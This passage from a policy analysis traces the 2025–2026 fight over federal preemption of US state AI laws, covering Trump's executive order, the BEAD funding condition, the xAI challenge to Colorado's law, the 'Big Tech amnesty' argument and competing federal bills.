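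The order makes states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funding "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This is the money left after states have paid to build networks, about $21 billion, or roughly half of the program. The order also tells other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep one of these grants by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. The Senate had considered a similar approach in June, but under that proposal Congress itself would have written the condition.

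That exception matters in court. Morrison Foerster explains that a funding condition must relate to the program's purpose and must not coerce the states. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because the money was partly meant to make travel safe. In 2012 the Court compared a threat to all of a state's Medicaid funding to a "gun to the head". The executive branch must also stay within the statute that created the program. During Trump's first term, appeals courts split over whether his administration could deny policing grants to cities that refused to help with immigration enforcement, so the outcome for BEAD is hard to predict.

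The order also gives assignments to two independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, but only after the Commerce Department publishes its list. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, had earlier suggested relying on a provision against state laws that prohibit telecommunications services. That provision seems hard to apply to most AI laws.

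The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when federal consumer law preempts a state law that requires changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The theory is that federal law forbids deceiving consumers, so a company cannot obey both laws if a state makes it change a true answer into a false one. Whether any state law does this is disputed, and the order says only that Colorado's act "may even force" models to produce false results.

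Finally, the order required Sacks and the president's science adviser to write a proposal for Congress to preempt state laws. The proposal had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' own use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined".

According to Morrison Foerster, these exemptions were the main change from the leaked draft, which had none. The task force, the list and the BEAD condition barely changed, and the draft's sentence about ineligible states is nearly word for word the one Trump signed, judging by the extract Broadband Breakfast (2025) published in November. The signed version also dropped the attack on California and the language about regulatory capture. It criticizes only Colorado by name, for "ideological bias". That brought the rhetoric closer to the conservatives' "woke"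 draft, but the order's powers still extend to any state AI law.

The opposition probably explains the exemptions. They appeared during the three weeks in which Republican governors and members of Congress were complaining, and child safety had been the most effective complaint since June. But the exemptions conceded little. Cruz had already offered Blackburn one for children's safety in the summer, and the new ones limit only what Trump's own advisers may propose to Congress. Under the order's text, the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still put one on its list. Axios called the populists' attempt to shape the order a failure, which was accurate as to the order's substance.

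Bannon judged the order unenforceable. He blamed Sacks, who he said "completely misleads the President on preemption". DeSantis had already objected that only Congress could preempt state legislation, and he kept preparing an AI bill for Florida.

### Enforcement in 2026

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline, in the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department's list, the BEAD notice and the FTC's statement were due on March 11, but all three were still unpublished more than a month later, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FCC's deadline depended on the publication of the Commerce Department's list, so it had not yet been set.

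The task force's first case was in Colorado, where Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in April to block the state's AI Act. On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. It did not lead with the commerce argument that the order lists first.

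On April 27 a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, barred Colorado from enforcing the act, which was due to take effect on June 30. Chung did not rule on whether the act was constitutional, though some accounts describe the order as a court blocking the law. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a decision on an injunction, which xAI had not yet requested. On May 14 a lighter replacement for the act became law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*.

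The administration can fairly count this as a success, though Colorado was already moving to revise its law. Governor Jared Polis had supported a delay in August 2025, months before the order, and his working group delivered a plan for a weaker law in March 2026, according to StateScoop. Legislators had not yet introduced a bill based on the plan when the Justice Department stepped in, with only weeks left in their session, so the lawsuit may well have hurried them. The draft replacement still regulated AI. Rocky Mountain Voice reported that it gave anyone turned down for a job or a loan a plain-language explanation within 30 days and the right to ask for human review, and pointed out that the constitutional questions could now carry over to the new law.

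The FTC eventually released a proposed statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and elsewhere (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Colorado had repealed the law at the center of the dispute by July 2026 (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

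No state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law. Lutnick told senators in February that states would keep their non-deployment funds, but it was still unclear how his department would apply the AI condition, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. In March NTIA, the agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance on which states were ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it directed part of the $21 billion to homes and businesses that still had no service, and put off other uses until it knew what serving them would cost. Its planned steps could take about nine months, based on figures in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

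The condition worked better as a threat. Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on the most advanced AI models after the White House intervened, and a Missouri bill on AI liability met warnings that the state could lose $900 million, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. It also reports that the White House was letting states go ahead with child protection rules for companion chatbots, which meant applying the child safety exemption more widely than the order required. Opponents of the BEAD condition had predicted in 2025 that it would put the most pressure on Republican-run states like Tennessee and Missouri. Informal pressure from the White House also doesn't require a list of onerous laws, and it gives a state nothing to challenge in court.

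### The states that legislated anyway

States generally kept regulating AI after the order. They had enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, up from 99 the year before, and in the first two months of 2026 legislators in 27 states filed 78 bills on chatbot safety alone, according to The Next Web (2026). California's law on the most powerful AI models and a broad Texas statute both took effect on January 1, three weeks after the signing. By June, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had all passed new laws, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The states that ignored his warning thus included three that voted for him in 2024, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. New York went further than most. From January 2027, its law requires AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to block users from making bioweapons or autonomous hacking tools, according to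 *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

States can also use older laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that they relied on ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. An order aimed at "State AI laws" does not clearly cover such a case.

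Florida defied Trump most openly but has so far achieved the least. State Senator Tom Leek, a Republican, filed DeSantis's "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", SB 482, on December 22, eleven days after Trump signed the executive order. The bill would have required parental consent before minors could use companion chatbots, made companies tell users when they were interacting with AI, and restricted some uses of people's likenesses, according to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*. DeSantis warned of an "age of darkness and deceit" if the state did nothing. At a committee hearing in February, Leek said, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you", as Local 10 reported in *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026).

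The state senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on March 4, but it died in the House nine days later without a vote (Florida Senate, 2026). DeSantis tried again in a special session in April, and the senate passed a new version 37 to 1 on April 28 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). That same day the Republican speaker of the House, Daniel Perez, refused to take it up. He said that nobody had filed a bill before the session began (Mitchell, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*, 2026) and argued that AI policy belonged at the federal level (WPTV, *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*).

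The second reason was Trump's position. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* recorded that the White House had been pressing Republicans in Florida and Utah. But Perez's House opposed most of what DeSantis wanted that year, according to News From The States' *Florida's AI Bill of Rights*, and the two chambers could barely negotiate a budget. The federal argument may have been convenient for a speaker already feuding with the governor.

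Sam Garrison has since replaced Perez as speaker. When the new legislature met on November 17, he urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, after two years in which the House had deferred to Washington, as Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (2026). In September, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026)).

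## The "Big Tech amnesty" argument and the replies to it

### The argument and the word

Congress has passed no general rules for AI, but the states have passed some. The "amnesty" argument is that if Congress cancels the states' rules without writing its own, AI companies will answer to nobody for harms people can already see, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide. Blackburn made a large part of this argument in her floor speech on July 1, 2025, saying that Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", according to IAPP.

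The argument also assumes that Congress would do nothing while a moratorium lasted. That is plausible, since companies already free of state rules would have little reason to accept federal ones. Jay Obernolte argued the reverse, IAPP reported. He said a moratorium was needed to keep state legislatures from obstructing a federal AI law, because they "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had resisted a federal privacy law the year before. The history of privacy law offers some support to both sides. Nguyen writes that a federal privacy law has stalled partly because of disputes over preemption, but meanwhile states like California gave their residents protections that Congress had not.

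Mike Davis popularized the phrase "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's show, where, according to Broadband Breakfast, he urged viewers to reject such an amnesty for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He may not have coined it. On June 30, the day of his main broadcast, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, also accused Congress of offering "AI amnesty". The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes her statement.

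Bannon's audience knew the word "amnesty" from immigration politics, where hard-liners apply it to any bill that gives legal status to people living in the country illegally. They often cite the 1986 law that legalized nearly three million immigrants in return for stricter enforcement, which they say never came. Preempting state laws now in exchange for federal rules later is a similar bargain, which probably helped the slogan. Davis himself compared preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. He blamed that law for creating unaccountable monopolies.

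"Amnesty" was partly wrong as a description of the moratorium, because federal law on fraud, civil rights and copyright would have stayed in force. Ted Cruz's June 25 draft would also still have let states pass "tech-neutral laws", such as broad consumer protection laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Under that draft, a parent suing a chatbot company for ordinary negligence would probably have been able to continue her case. The June 29 compromise made this less certain, because companies could have used its burden test against lawsuits already under way, as a coalition of more than 130 organizations warned.

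The word "amnesty" fits much better for duties that exist only in AI laws. Utah, for example, could not have enforced its new disclosure rule for mental health chatbots while the moratorium lasted, and no general federal AI law imposed the same duty. Preemption would have exempted companies from laws like this one but left them subject to many other laws.

### Different objections under one name

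The people who used the word "amnesty" and their allies had different objections to preemption, and a federal law could satisfy only some of these objections.

Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis defended the states' right to govern themselves. Greene wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so restricting the states was potentially dangerous. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed setting any federal standard yet, saying "Let the states experiment" (quoted in Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Anyone who held strictly to states' rights would object even to a good federal law, but DeSantis accepts that Congress could preempt state law.

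Blackburn's objection concerned children and creators, including what she called Tennessee's "vibrant creative community". Davis shared it, telling Nguyen that the "AI oligarchs" wanted to "steal every copyright in the world" and "harm kids for profit". This objection had the most evidence behind it because states had already passed laws on these subjects. Tutor (2025) argued in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* that a moratorium would paralyze the country's most promising online protections for children. A strong enough federal law would meet this objection.

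Davis also told Bannon's audience that AI companies could "just ignore" laws in Florida and Texas that make it harder to censor conservatives. Those laws restrict how social media companies moderate posts, and the moratorium's broad definition of automated decision systems might well have covered the software that ranks and removes posts. But in 2024 the Supreme Court had expressed strong doubts that states may control such decisions at all, so the moratorium would have taken away less than Davis implied.

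Bannon cared more about jobs and concentrated power. "I'm not against AI", he told Nguyen, but he opposed an unregulated AI "driven by four people". *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he later said AI was keeping people in their twenties out of administrative and junior technical work, and that this was reducing Trump's support among young voters. The state laws at stake mostly did little to protect jobs, but Joe Allen connected them to Bannon's concerns when he told Mitchell that states could "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI and should impede the companies' advancement as much as possible. A supporter of preemption could quote that as proof that state regulation was a way to slow the industry down.

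Allen's religious objection to building superhuman minds is harder to satisfy with legislation. Tennessee's voice-cloning law and Utah's chatbot law do not stop anyone from building them. Other religious conservatives wanted much less. A group of faith leaders that included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals told Congress, "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it", and did not ask lawmakers to halt progress.

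### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption had a serious argument about small companies. A firm with ten employees has to check the same fifty sets of rules as a firm with a hundred thousand, but has far less money for lawyers. Obernolte defended the moratorium on these grounds, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said a national standard would benefit smaller technology companies. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) cited more than 1,000 AI bills proposed in the states in the first half of that year and called the rush to pass them "deeply troubling", largely because of the bills' quality.

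However, most bills never become law. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, answered that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules. Nguyen describes the patchwork of privacy and child safety rules as inconvenient for the industry but not a threat to its existence. States can also exempt small firms, as New York did in its law on dangerous AI capabilities. The cost to small firms is a better reason to simplify the laws than to suspend nearly all of them.

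David Sacks called the moratorium the "correct small government position". He had a point if small government means fewer regulations. Johnson and Greene were using another conservative meaning, in which the federal government leaves decisions to the states. A moratorium is the opposite of small government in that sense, because it reduces regulation by having the federal government overrule fifty state legislatures.

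A better argument is that one state's rules can affect people in other states. Sacks wrote in December 2025 that a model developed in one state, trained in another and delivered over the internet is "clearly interstate commerce", as MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported. An article in Lawfare explains that the problem is worse for AI than for many products because each training run costs millions or even billions of dollars, so developers do not train a separate version of their leading model for each state. If California changes how companies train models, it may also change the model used by Texans, who have no vote in California.

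JD Vance made a partisan argument for preemption, saying it would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Sacks raised the same concern in his reply to Davis about censorship. He wrote that Republican states could do little to protect conservatives from biased AI when states like California had the most market power. In his view, only a federal framework could keep AI unbiased. Some Republicans worried that a future Democratic administration could turn that framework against them.

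The argument about training is strong, but it applies to only some state laws. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself, or that nobody may clone a singer's voice without permission, does not require a company to retrain its model for the whole country. The complaint about "a few bad apples" from Heritage's Wes Hodges depends on this kind of distinction. The Supreme Court also allows state laws to have some effect in other states. In 2023 it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

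The supporters' most urgent reason was competition with China. Howard Lutnick said the moratorium would let American companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". Heritage's Daniel Cochrane replied that everyone in the conservative movement wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". Josh Hawley wanted to restrict China's access to American chips, while the administration was defending Nvidia's sales there. The country could restrict chips and preempt state laws at the same time, so Hawley's position does not refute Lutnick's. But Lutnick's argument depends on state laws slowing American developers enough to matter, and a law on cloned voices or therapy chatbots is unlikely to do that.

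### What polls of Republicans measured

The opponents said Trump's own voters agreed with them. Their most direct evidence was a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposed the moratorium. It found that Americans opposed the measure three to one, and that Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 percentage points. The Tech Oversight Project publicized the result without the sample size or the question, so its precision is hard to judge. The wording could have mattered a great deal, because few people had heard of the moratorium. Many people will say no if asked about stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, but some of them would probably say yes if asked about replacing fifty sets of rules with one national standard.

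A Tech Oversight Project poll, conducted with the firm Public Policy Polling, found that 54 percent of Trump voters thought the big technology companies were just trying to appeal to Trump. The group describes this as a response to chief executives "taking actions to appear more MAGA". If the interviewers used similar words, the question was somewhat leading.

In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, which had no stake in the dispute, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt "more concerned than excited" about the growing use of AI, according to UnHerd. People with that concern might want federal rules, state rules or both. Fortune (2026) reported that in repeated polls, most Republicans feared AI's effect on jobs and its possible harm to education and children's mental health. Republican voters' unease about AI is well established, but there is much less evidence that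 they care which level of government regulates it.

### The four Cs

By December 2025, Davis was naming his terms for accepting preemption. South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* reports that he told Bannon's audience a federal framework had to address children, conservatives, communities and creators. If it did not, he warned, "We'll stop it again." He welcomed a proposed framework because it rejected the "total amnesty" that technology leaders had first wanted, and he said talks with Sacks and the rest of Trump's AI team were continuing.

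Three of the Cs stand for familiar demands: keeping explicit content from children, preventing political bias against conservatives, and protecting creators' ownership of their work. "Communities" mostly refers to the local costs of AI, such as higher electricity bills near data centers. The list leaves out state sovereignty, Bannon's worry about jobs, and Allen's religious objection. It therefore reduces the "amnesty" argument to a complaint about the terms of preemption, and Congress could fix those terms.

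Blackburn was already drafting a law on these lines. She said that Trump had asked her to introduce it, and in March 2026 she released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She now wanted a single federal rulebook, and wrote in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* that the draft would impose a duty of care toward children, protect intellectual property, shield communities from the costs of AI development and require platforms to promote "viewpoint diversity".

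Two days after her draft, the White House published its own legislative framework, which Trump's December order had required. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, Congress would preempt state laws that placed undue burdens on AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting consumers and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

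The framework only partly met Davis's terms. It called for parental controls, safeguards against self-harm and protection from rising electricity bills. For creators, it proposed federal rules on digital replicas but left the courts to decide whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. Its free speech section would stop federal agencies from pressing AI companies to censor lawful content, but Davis had mainly complained about censorship by the companies themselves. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* pointed out that the framework also did not address large-scale job losses, AI's possible use in making biological weapons, or loss of human control over AI.

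### The May letter and the bills of 2026

Bannon wanted much stronger federal rules. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies sent the president a letter asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. The letter compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter, and its signers included the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. Their request is hard to describe as a states' rights position because it would give Washington a power over AI that no state had.

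Fortune reported that same month that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back out of signing an executive order on AI. In early June he signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new models, though the letter had asked for mandatory reviews.

On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This division between development and use is close to the one that the argument about training supports. Tennessee's voice law and Utah's chatbot law would probably survive. California would lose its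 law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

The draft would also replace some of the state rules it removed with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. "Amnesty" poorly describes that part of the bill, but it still fits preempting the California law on training data if nothing equivalent replaces it.

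Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a floor into a ceiling by preventing states from going beyond federal rules as the technology changed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry and labor groups also opposed the bill, but described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

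The White House was meanwhile exploring another bargain, offering to back the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas and a federal age-verification rule in return for preemption, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The first two covered causes that Blackburn had championed. On June 11, DeSantis responded to reports of the talks by saying that preemption without a broader regulatory framework would be an "amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. He was applying the phrase to a deal that would give companies some new duties, so his objection was now that those duties were not broad enough.

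None of these proposals became law before the midterm elections. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

The Democrats' gains in November make stronger federal rules more likely, but Trump can still veto them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to push Congress toward lighter rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Such a standard would probably need Trump's signature and Democratic votes. Trump has asked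 for preemption, and many Democrats will want substantial federal rules before they agree to it.
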